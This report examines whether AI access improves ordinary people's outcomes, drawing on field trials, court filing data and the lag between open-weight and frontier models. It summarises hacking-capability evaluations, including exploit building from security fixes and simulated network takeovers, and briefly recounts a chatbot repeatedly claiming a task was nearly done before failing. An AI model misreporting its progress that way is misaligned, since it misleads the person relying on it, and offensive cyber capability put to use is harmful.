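Page hopes that laypeople will use chatbots to check their doctors' advice, and Amodei fears that amateurs will use one without safeguards to make weapons. Both assume that access to a capable AI system lets a person do much of what only an expert could do before. Researchers have tested versions of that assumption with call-centre staff, small business owners, people trying to understand their symptoms and people suing without a lawyer. AI fairly reliably improves people's work on tasks that someone else has defined, but there is much less evidence that it improves their lives or their position against anyone else.

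### The steps between access and a stronger position

A tenant with access to a chatbot gains power from it only if the tenant uses it and does better work as a result, such as writing a clearer answer to an eviction claim. The clearer answer then has to change the outcome, so that the tenant stays in the home. The tenant's position also has to improve relative to the landlord's, which may not happen if the landlord writes better claims too.

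Some people with access to AI drop out at each step between having access and acting successfully. Suppose 1,000 people have access to AI and half of them use it. Of the users, 40% use it for something that matters to their lives. Of those, 30% have the time, money or legal standing to act on what they learn, and half of those who act succeed. That leaves 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 30 people who succeed.

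Giving access to another 1,000 people would raise the number of successes to 60. Raising the share who can act from 30% to 60% would do the same, and would require legal aid, shorter working hours or cash, but no new technology. Sen calls these conversion factors. The two policies have the same effect only if the second 1,000 people behave like the first. If only a quarter of them used AI, they would add 15 successes instead of 30. Access also can't be expanded once everyone has it.

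The figure of 30 does not show how many people succeeded because of AI. If 20 of them would have succeeded anyway, with a search engine or a neighbour's help, AI made the difference for ten. Trials with a comparison group are therefore more useful here than counts of users.

### From access to use

Even people with access to an AI system often don't use it. Penda Health, which runs medical centres in Nairobi, gave its clinicians a tool that commented on their decisions when they clicked a button in the patient's record. The first version showed early promise for improving the quality of care, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025).

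Employers also decide who can use AI at work. In *AI and the new inequality question* (Aghnia, 2026), the co-founder of a school that sells AI courses points out that some organisations supply approved tools while others block them, that small businesses may depend on free versions, and that public services often face stricter rules and older systems. The essay offers no data on the size of these gaps. When researchers have asked workers about the benefits of AI, workers have reported modest ones. A 2024 study of eleven occupations in Denmark, summarised in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), found that chatbot users estimated they saved about 2.8% of their working hours, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week.

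### From use to better work

The best-known evidence that AI helps the weakest workers most comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered customers' questions for a company that sells business software. Agents got an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, read each chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore.

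Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, while the best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Agents who had the assistant and two months in the job did as well as colleagues without it who had more than six months. Agents kept some of the gain when software outages stopped the AI's suggestions, so they seem to have learned something. Customers were also politer, and new staff were less likely to quit.

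That is the result Autor hoped for, but the data did not include wages. A company whose novices improve this quickly may hire more of them or look for a system that replaces them. A later field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, had more mixed results for the work itself. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI improved agents' exchanges with customers but did not increase how often their problems were solved, and that it disrupted the work of the top performers.

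Call-centre staff have passed the same hiring process, so they differ less from one another than people in the general population do. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, therefore recruited 1,174 Argentinians aged 25 to 45 with very different amounts of education. Each participant read an email from an imaginary boss, studied several sources of information and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

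Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large. The assistant raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834. The more educated group still scored slightly higher with AI, partly because they wrote more detailed prompts.

Cruces and colleagues paid participants in this experiment by rank, comparing each person only with others who had the same level of education and the same access to AI. The top third received 25,000 pesos (about $18), the middle third half that and the bottom third nothing. People with AI did much better work but on average earned exactly the same as people without it. The researchers chose this payment rule for simplicity and fairness, so the equal earnings aren't a finding about wages. But promotions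 and scholarships work in much the same way when all the competitors have the same assistant.

AI can also fail to improve the work. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

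When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models identified one less than 34.5% of the time, less often than people without them. The two groups did about equally well at deciding what to do next, and most people in both got it wrong.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the information needed. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Two people who described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words got opposite advice, one to seek emergency care and the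 other to lie down in a dark room.

The three models date from 2024. Current models are much stronger, so they would probably make fewer wrong suggestions and might ask about the missing symptoms. But neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people would do in this trial, so confirming the improvement would take another trial with people.

### From better work to better outcomes in business

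Running a small business is a harder test, because the owner has to decide what the problem is. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a WhatsApp business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other half an ordinary business guide.

On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit, but this average seems to combine two opposite effects. According to the published version of the study, the adviser made entrepreneurs who were already doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while those who were doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but put different parts of it into practice. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers attribute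 the difference to judgement.

Sensible advice can hurt a business. Suppose a shop buys bread at 50 shillings a loaf and sells it at 60, and the adviser suggests three changes, including a 10% price cut. At 54 shillings the shop makes 4 shillings a loaf instead of 10, so it has to sell two and a half times as many loaves to earn the same. An experienced owner sees this and picks another suggestion. A struggling owner may choose the price cut because it is the easiest.

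If few people know what to do with AI, teaching them should help even those who already have access. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested this idea in *Mapping AI into Production* with 515 fast-growing startups. All of them received technical training and credits for using leading AI models, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

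The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, but they did not want more staff and wanted 39.5% less outside investment. A lesson about where AI is useful therefore had a large effect even though both groups had the same access. In the earlier example, such a lesson would raise the later shares and leave the 1,000 unchanged.

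The lesson did not help everyone equally. Revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, and a figure like 1.9 can come from very few firms. If nine firms in ten still earn $1,000 and the tenth goes from $1,000 to $10,000, average revenue is 1.9 times what it was, but the typical firm has gained nothing. These firms were also ambitious startups in a competitive programme, which makes them very different from a kiosk in Nairobi.

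### Going to court without a lawyer

The largest change outside the workplace has been in American courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that for almost two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners, involved someone without a lawyer. In fiscal year 2025 the share was 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, compared with an average of 23,210 before the rise. Nearly all the extra cases came from plaintiffs without lawyers, while lawyers filed about as many cases as before, which suggests that many of these plaintiffs would otherwise not have sued.

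Whether AI caused the rise in filings by people without lawyers is disputed, because chatbots became available to everyone at once, leaving no group without access for comparison. In Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critic argues that economic hardship explains the rise at least as well. Household debt has climbed, and filings by people without lawyers began rising in 2021, as they did after 2008. People who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. But that would produce more defendants without lawyers, and Shah and Levy found fewer, about 3,900 in the 2025 fiscal year against a yearly average of 4,650 from 2015 to 2022.

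The critic's other explanation is harder to dismiss. In 2025, federal agencies abandoned many of the cases they used to bring for consumers and victims of discrimination, which may have led people to file their own lawsuits.

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, compared ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in 89 federal districts. Self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison removes the effects of causes that both groups share, such as a change in how a court treats people without lawyers. It does not remove the effects of debt or the retreat of the agencies, which mostly affect people outside prison.

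AI very probably still played a part. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, written by lawyers and laypeople, through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The Georgetown critic is right that such software makes mistakes, but most of those mistakes would also have appeared in the complaints from before 2023.

Results in court are less impressive. Among cases that ended within 180 days, plaintiffs and defendants without lawyers won outright less than 1% of the time, both before and after chatbots arrived. Settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, and from 20% to 23% of outcomes. That may be a gain, since more people now get something, but nobody knows what the settlements were worth. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it is "sort of unclear" whether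 people have substantively more access to justice.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, identified complaints that AI had probably helped to write, using features such as even sentence lengths and typical AI vocabulary. These complaints cited more law than others that laypeople had drafted freely, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, against 53.6% of the rest, and they did not win more often. Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI may have widened access to drafting without widening effective access, meaning the ability to survive a judge's initial review and get a useful result. The comparison can't show that AI made any complaint worse, because people with weak cases may be more likely to need a chatbot.

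Of the people filing these complaints, 79.4% had not appeared before in Cohen-Sasson's sample, compared with 70.2% of other filers. This is evidence against the idea that a few serial litigants account for the surge. These filers were not especially poor either. The share of self-represented plaintiffs whose fees the court waived fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. AI use varied by region, from 14.9% of such complaints in the federal circuit that covers the West Coast to 33.3% in the one that includes Colorado.

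A model from Zhang and colleagues helps explain why filings can rise without more success per case. A person with a claim worth v can pay a lawyer p and win with probability πL, draft the papers alone with effort worth d and win with a lower probability πS, or give up. Acting alone is best when v lies between d/πS and (p − d)/(πL − πS). If, to use invented numbers, a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60% of the time, and a person acting alone puts in $1,000 worth of effort and wins 20% of the time, then people with claims between $5,000 and $10,000 go to court alone.

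If AI halves the effort, the range of claims that people bring without a lawyer becomes $2,500 to $11,250. People with claims of $2,500 to $5,000 used to give up and now have a one in five chance of winning. People with claims of $10,000 to $11,250 used to hire a lawyer and now don't, so their chance falls from 60% to 20%. Their choice is reasonable because they save more in fees than they lose in expected winnings, but more people are now in court with poor odds. The model holds those odds fixed. AI that could both draft and argue a case would raise them, though in an October 2026 evaluation that Zhang and colleagues cite, the leading AI model fully passed only about a quarter of the complex legal tasks.

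For some people, getting a hearing is valuable even if they lose. Cohen-Sasson notes that a plaintiff whose case a judge dismisses was at least able to bring it, and that if the success rate stays the same, more filings mean more people succeed.

### When the other side has AI too

These gains would not improve a person's relative position if their opponents gained as much. In the federal courts, both sides have become busier. In the first 180 days of a case, the number of filings, orders and other record entries per case rose by 38% where at least one party had no lawyer and by 23% where every party had one. Cases still take as long as they did before. Shah and Levy think this could become an arms race that takes up judges' time without settling more disputes, much like the one in the hypothetical landlord case.

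They also describe how laypeople could gain an advantage over government agencies. An agency cannot easily expand its legal staff, so plaintiffs whose drafting costs have fallen sharply may send it more claims than it can answer. Many of the fastest-growing types of case, such as civil rights claims, are often against the government. Whether this helps plaintiffs depends on whether an overloaded agency settles or just takes longer to respond.

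The largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025 with hardly any increase in billable hours. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that makes tests of legal AI, suggest that as AI improves cheaper firms, the clients who care most about price leave the expensive firms, which can then charge more to those who remain. Much of this movement began before chatbots, so the rise in revenue doesn't prove that AI had an effect. But it does show that cheap expertise for the public can coexist with more expensive expertise for companies.

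### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Activity | Measure | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Answering customers | Problems solved an hour | Less skilled agents |
| Cruces and colleagues | Replying to a boss's email | Score | Less educated people |
| Bean and colleagues | Interpreting symptoms | Correct answers | Nobody |
| Otis and colleagues | Running a small business | Revenue and profit | Already successful owners, perhaps |
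| Kim, Kim and Koning | Running a startup | Revenue | The top tenth or so |

The table suggests that AI narrows gaps when someone else has defined the task and supplied the relevant information. The customer-support assistant read the chat directly, so agents never had to explain the problem. Bean's participants had to explain the problem themselves, and half of those sampled left something out at first. The Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask, choose among the answers and carry out their choice with their own money.

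Feedback also differs in speed and clarity. A support agent usually learns within minutes whether a suggestion worked and can handle the next customer differently. A shopkeeper who cuts prices may wait weeks to see a result, which also depends on the season and the shop next door. Someone suing for the first time gets one verdict, often when it's too late to try anything else.

It also matters whether performance is measured in absolute or relative terms. Everyone can solve more problems per hour at the same time, but revenue depends partly on taking customers from others. In one experiment that Cruces and colleagues review, AI helped the stronger debaters more at a university debating competition, where only relative performance counts.

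This pattern doesn't always hold. The same review includes three field experiments in which less experienced software developers gained most from AI, and a study of more than 160,000 developers in which experienced ones gained most. Who benefits most could also change as models improve. A system that chose the right advice as well as supplying it would remove the advantage that the better Kenyan owners had, although owners would then decide less for themselves.

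### Feeling more able and being more able

People who use AI every day often say it has changed what they can do. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025, using video diaries and long interviews at home or at work. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. A parent in Singapore felt better able to judge the specialists treating their autistic son. An American woman credited her chatbot with helping her get an abusive manager fired.

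These accounts are sincere, but they show how people feel, and the feeling persists despite much contrary evidence. One business owner asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt AI had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that a tool works, although companies and optimists often cite it.

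Beacock and colleagues found that people with unpredictable lives and little support reported the largest gains. AI may be filling a gap for them, or they may have reported larger gains because they hoped for more from it. Few people felt that AI gave them more influence over institutions such as the government, over the labour market or over AI itself, and one German participant spoke of "a feeling of powerlessness" about its effect on society. Sen's warning about adaptive preferences was that people can become content with deprivation, but they can also be pleased with a gain that doesn't exist.

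*AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. Users mostly reported practical benefits, such as finishing tasks and finding information, and those who felt more in control of the AI also reported larger gains in capability. Control may help, or confident people may give higher answers to both questions. The survey is not fully independent of the interview study, which Google's Jigsaw unit funded, because two researchers worked on both.

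Testing people without the assistant is a better measure of their ability. Straight after the main task, Cruces and colleagues asked participants to explain the root cause of the business problem and recall details without help. Less educated participants who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they had not simply relied on the assistant to do the task. But this gain was much smaller than the one they had while using AI, and a clear gap between the education groups returned. Participants who had used AI heavily did substantially better in the follow-up only if they had also worked hard on the task themselves.

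Someone who can write a good legal letter only with an AI assistant can still write one. But unlike a learned skill, that ability depends on the supplier's terms and can be lost if the subscription lapses.

### Trials that would settle the question

Most of the experiments measure only the quality of the work or follow people for too short a time. A trial that could answer the question would track outcomes for a year or more, such as people's income, whether they keep their home, how much they receive in a settlement and what raise they negotiate with an employer. The Kenyan trial comes closest because it measured profits.

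Chatbots are now so widely available that researchers can't easily withhold access, but they can vary the support that comes with it, as Kim, Kim and Koning did. For example, researchers could give one group of tenants facing eviction training in using AI for their case, another a few hours with a legal adviser, a third both, and a fourth neither. The results would test the chain's prediction. If doubling either share alone raises successes from 30 to 60, doubling both should raise them to 120, more than the 90 expected from adding the separate gains. If the group with both did no better than the group with an adviser alone, AI would be adding little.

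Such trials need to be large when success is rare. To detect a rise in outright court wins from 1% to 2% by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group. They would need fewer to detect an effect on the size of settlements or on whether a tenant is still in the home a year later.

Researchers also need to separate absolute gains from relative ones, which ordinary trials mix together. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs and researchers give 50 of them AI coaching. The coached applicants get seven of the jobs and the others get three, so coaching appears to more than double a person's chances, from 6% to 14%. But if all 100 were coached, there would still be only ten jobs. To find out how much of a gain comes at other people's expense, researchers can coach a few job seekers in some towns and nearly all of them in others, then compare how many people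 in each town found work and at what pay.

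## How far is widely available AI behind the best?

In most of these trials, everyone given AI had the same assistant. Outside the trials, AI companies use models nobody else has, paying customers use somewhat weaker ones, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run open-weight models, which trail both. Whether AI spreads power depends partly on how long everyone else waits for the capabilities leading companies already have, and what those companies can do in the meantime.

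### Open-weight models

One way to measure how far an open-weight model is behind is to find when a closed model on public sale first matched its test score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method and found that, as of 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

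This lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 120 days and always started 64 days behind, the lag would climb from 64 to 184 days between releases and average 124 days. The lag reported at a launch would therefore be shorter than the usual lag.

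Other evaluators have used their own tests. The research group Epoch AI has published *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), which covers general ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), which covers hacking. Two government bodies have also published results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

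| Evaluator | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson | Average since January 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

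The measured lag depends heavily on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a post that compares 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may train on published questions, deliberately or not. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI had written itself. A firm's own work is more like a private test than a public one, so the longer lags are probably the better guide for most users.

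Estimates also change a lot from month to month. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 for text while costing 40% less. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* warned that Chinese models could fall nine months behind. The United States had tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Several Chinese companies deny relying on distillation. If they do rely on it, closed companies can lengthen the lag by guarding their output, and the models that let people avoid those companies' products still partly depend on those companies.

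### Price, and why American firms use Chinese models

Waiting a few months for the same ability saves a lot of money. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of hacking tasks that both always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, a saving of 60%. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28, a saving of 98%.

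Closed companies are cutting prices too. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi notes that in charts OpenAI chose to publish in November, its new models usually reach a given score at a much lower cost than Anthropic's do. A $20 monthly subscription includes GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models on sale.

Developers have responded to the price difference by using more open-weight models. On Vercel, a platform that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, open-weight models' share of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) rose from 7% at the end of 2025 to more than 71% in September 2026, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. Their share of spending was only about 23%, which implies that a closed model's token cost about eight times as much, since (0.77/0.29) ÷ (0.23/0.71) ≈ 8. Developers still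 paid the higher price for some of their work, probably the hardest part. Vercel's customers are not typical of all AI users.

Many of these open-weight models are Chinese. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American firms that use Chinese models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, the chairs consider this a security risk and think firms would need years to remove the models. The chairs want to ban Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models instead.

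The chairs' worry about dependence applies less to a downloaded model than to a rented one. As AISI points out, the developer of an open-weight model cannot change or withdraw a copy that someone is already running. In Pettit's terms, a firm that runs Kimi on its own machines has no doorkeeper, unlike one that rents Claude or GPT. Kimi's Chinese developer could still have trained hidden behaviour into the model, and it can stop publishing new ones. On Raschka's figures, a firm that replaced Kimi with Ergo would lose about three months of progress, on top of the cost of switching.

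### Models that companies keep to themselves

Raschka's comparison leaves out models that AI companies use but do not sell. Nobody outside the companies has measured how many months ahead those models are, so the evidence is mostly what insiders say. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources. Business Today's summary of it, *'Stop training new models'*, describes the unreleased models as far more capable than the public ones. An unreleased version of Claude helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

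Having a model before its general release also helps its owner compete. The head of OpenAI's coding product said in September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available", and that it had let the team bring some plans forward by six months (Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*). A manager promoting a product has a commercial reason to exaggerate, but the company also had a commercial reason to hold the model back.

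CAISI's tests give a rough idea of the differences because they include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected users. On a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 (then on public sale) 41%, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 21%. But on a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Mythos Preview 66%. CAISI switched off some of the closed models' safeguards for these tests, so ordinary customers would have got less help with hacking than the scores suggest.

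The internal lead adds to the open-weight lag. If companies are three months ahead of what they sell, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about six months behind the best model in existence. Amodei has proposed a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help build a better one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants to limit the internal lead by requiring companies to release a model to the public at least 90 days before using it this way. Patel's rule would stop a company from building several generations of models in secret, each with help from the last, but it would conflict with any safety limit that kept a dangerous model off the market.

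### Chips and data centres

Hardware is the most concentrated resource. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. They say that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. These companies don't use all the compute they control, because they rent some of their chips to customers, but they can choose which customers to rent to.

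Publishing a model's weights does not give anyone the hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), which take up three terabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so just storing the model takes 11 chips. A tenants' group, for example, would have to rent that hardware or pay someone who runs the model.

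Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But the gap at any one time is large. On an index that Tom's Hardware quotes, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, Kimi K3.1 Pro 47, and Qwen 3.8-27B, which can often run on a personal computer, 20.

### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

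Suppose that the best model's capability doubles every d months and another model reaches the same capability L months later. The best model is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as the other, because capability doubles L/d times during the lag. With a lag of six months, it is twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, and four times as capable if it doubles every three. When progress speeds up, the best model's relative advantage therefore grows even if the lag stays constant, as Cotra argued about a lead of a few months.

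Lyptus Research measures a model's hacking ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time they would take a person. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports Lyptus's findings that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models trail the leader by about 5.7 months, so the leader can complete tasks about twice as long. At the average pace since 2019, a doubling every 9.8 months, the same lag would mean tasks about 1.5 times as long.

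Even if the best models and open models improve at the same rate, the gap in hours between the tasks they can handle keeps growing. The best models could handle tasks of about three hours, and open models tasks of about an hour and a half. If both lengths keep doubling every 5.7 months, a year later they will be about 13 hours and six and a half hours.

Lyptus's measure leaves out much of what determines power. It covers only hacking, and a system that can work for twice as long does not make its owner twice as powerful. Its results also depend on how much the user spends. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. At that doubling time, the larger budget gave the same gain as ten months of progress, which is more than the open-weight lag. A well-funded user of an older model may therefore do better than someone with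 the newest model and little money. But extra spending does not always help. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled.

### When the lead matters

A lead in AI matters most when two parties compete for the same thing. If two investment funds are looking for the same mispriced share, the fund whose system finds it first takes most of the profit, so a small lead can be worth a lot. In a lawsuit, a better system might find the one damaging email among a million documents, but it has no further advantage in that search if the other side's system finds the email too.

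In cyber defence, AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. But attackers do not always need to catch up. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Whether users are protected then depends on how quickly they get the update.

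Repeated attempts can also make up for a weaker model's unreliability. In tests that NIST (2026) published in July, Kimi K3 took over the simulated network in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models sold to the public succeeded in six and seven. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The simulation has no active defenders and does not penalise setting off alarms, so repeated attempts on a real network would be riskier for an attacker.

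A model used to understand a lease or a diagnosis only needs to be good enough for that task, and it stays just as useful when other people have better ones. In CAISI's results, gaps are closing on easier tasks and staying open on harder ones. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, against 99.5% for Mythos Preview, but it scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on building attacks.

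Understanding a document often leads to a contest with the other party, though. A tenant who has read the lease may want to change it, and the landlord may have a better AI system for negotiating.

### Differences in who has agents

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin et al., 2025) studies this problem for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. It defines agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that may arise from differences in people's access to agents, the quality of those agents, and how many each person can run.

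People have access to an AI agent only if they can afford it, understand it and use it in their own language. An agent's quality depends on its intelligence, speed, reliability and manner, and on the tools it can use. An agent that can read a bank's rules but cannot log in can only give advice, so companies that control logins and databases influence how useful everyone else's agents are.

The number of agents matters because they can try different approaches at once. If one agent has a 30% chance of finding the flaw in a contract, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten agents searching independently will find it, while a single better agent might have a 60% chance. But if all ten reason the same way, they miss the same flaws and do little better than one. Sharp and colleagues cite research that supports both points, with mixed teams gaining more than large teams of similar agents.

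They think agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. Directing many agents is more like having a workforce than a better tool, and agents may bargain directly with one another, so that a contest between people becomes one between their systems. People inside AI companies already have such workforces. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay (Liberty). A $20 monthly subscription costs $600 over two and a half years, although it may include more usage than $20 buys at those prices.

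Skill also makes a difference. According to Axios' *The three realities of AI*, Anthropic found in March that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. Practice may explain this, or people who do badly may give up before they become experienced.

Agents can also reduce inequality. Sharp and colleagues suggest that agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people on low incomes, who suffer most from paperwork. They also suggest that agents could let small firms do work that used to need many staff. But people with few alternatives would depend most on their agents and lose most if the service failed or got worse.

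*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) also cites early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose negotiations, but questions whether this is necessarily worse than existing inequality. Online platforms already have great power over their users, and an agent that works for the user could reduce it. The paper discusses certifying agents as one remedy, so that people can deal only with agents of similar ability, but a landlord with a much better agent than a tenant's would have little reason to agree to this.

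A more ambitious proposal is universal basic agency, which would entitle everyone to a useful AI agent, even if some people had better agents or more of them. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, things people need whatever else they want. Sharp and colleagues warn that a government that relied on one supplier could lock people into that supplier. A basic agent would be enough to claim a benefit or understand a lease, but the result of a negotiation would still depend on the other side's agent.

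### The trend in each gap

Estimates differ on whether widely available AI is keeping up with the best. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a blog post by the AI company Doubleword, found that the average lag across 18 measures stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag in coding shrank from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others grew moderately.

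A constant average lag is good news only if progress is not accelerating. If the lag stays at five months while the doubling time for capability falls from six months to four, the best AI goes from 1.8 times as capable as widely available AI to 2.4 times. To keep the ratio at 1.8, the lag would have to fall to about 3.3 months. Researchers therefore need to track the lag and the doubling time for several years, using private tests, and publish the ratio as well as the lag.

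The internal lead is the hardest to track because only the companies have the data. If they published the date they began using each model internally and its scores at that time, outsiders could see how long the public waited for the same ability. Tracking prices would require someone to pay the cheapest capable supplier each year to complete the same set of tasks. Figures on compute should separate what a company owns from what it uses itself.

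Sharp and colleagues would also record how many people in each income group use agents, compare free and paid agents on the same tasks, and have them negotiate against each other in controlled tests. If paid agents kept winning better terms while the gap in test scores narrowed, the lag in months would be the wrong measure to track.

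## Who grants and withdraws access to the strongest models?

Measuring a lag in months assumes that anyone who can pay is allowed to use the best public model, which was not true for parts of 2026. Anthropic and Google gave some of their strongest models only to selected users, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release, and officials asked companies not to give new models to the British government's testers.

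### The companies' lists

On 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It did not plan to release the model to the public.

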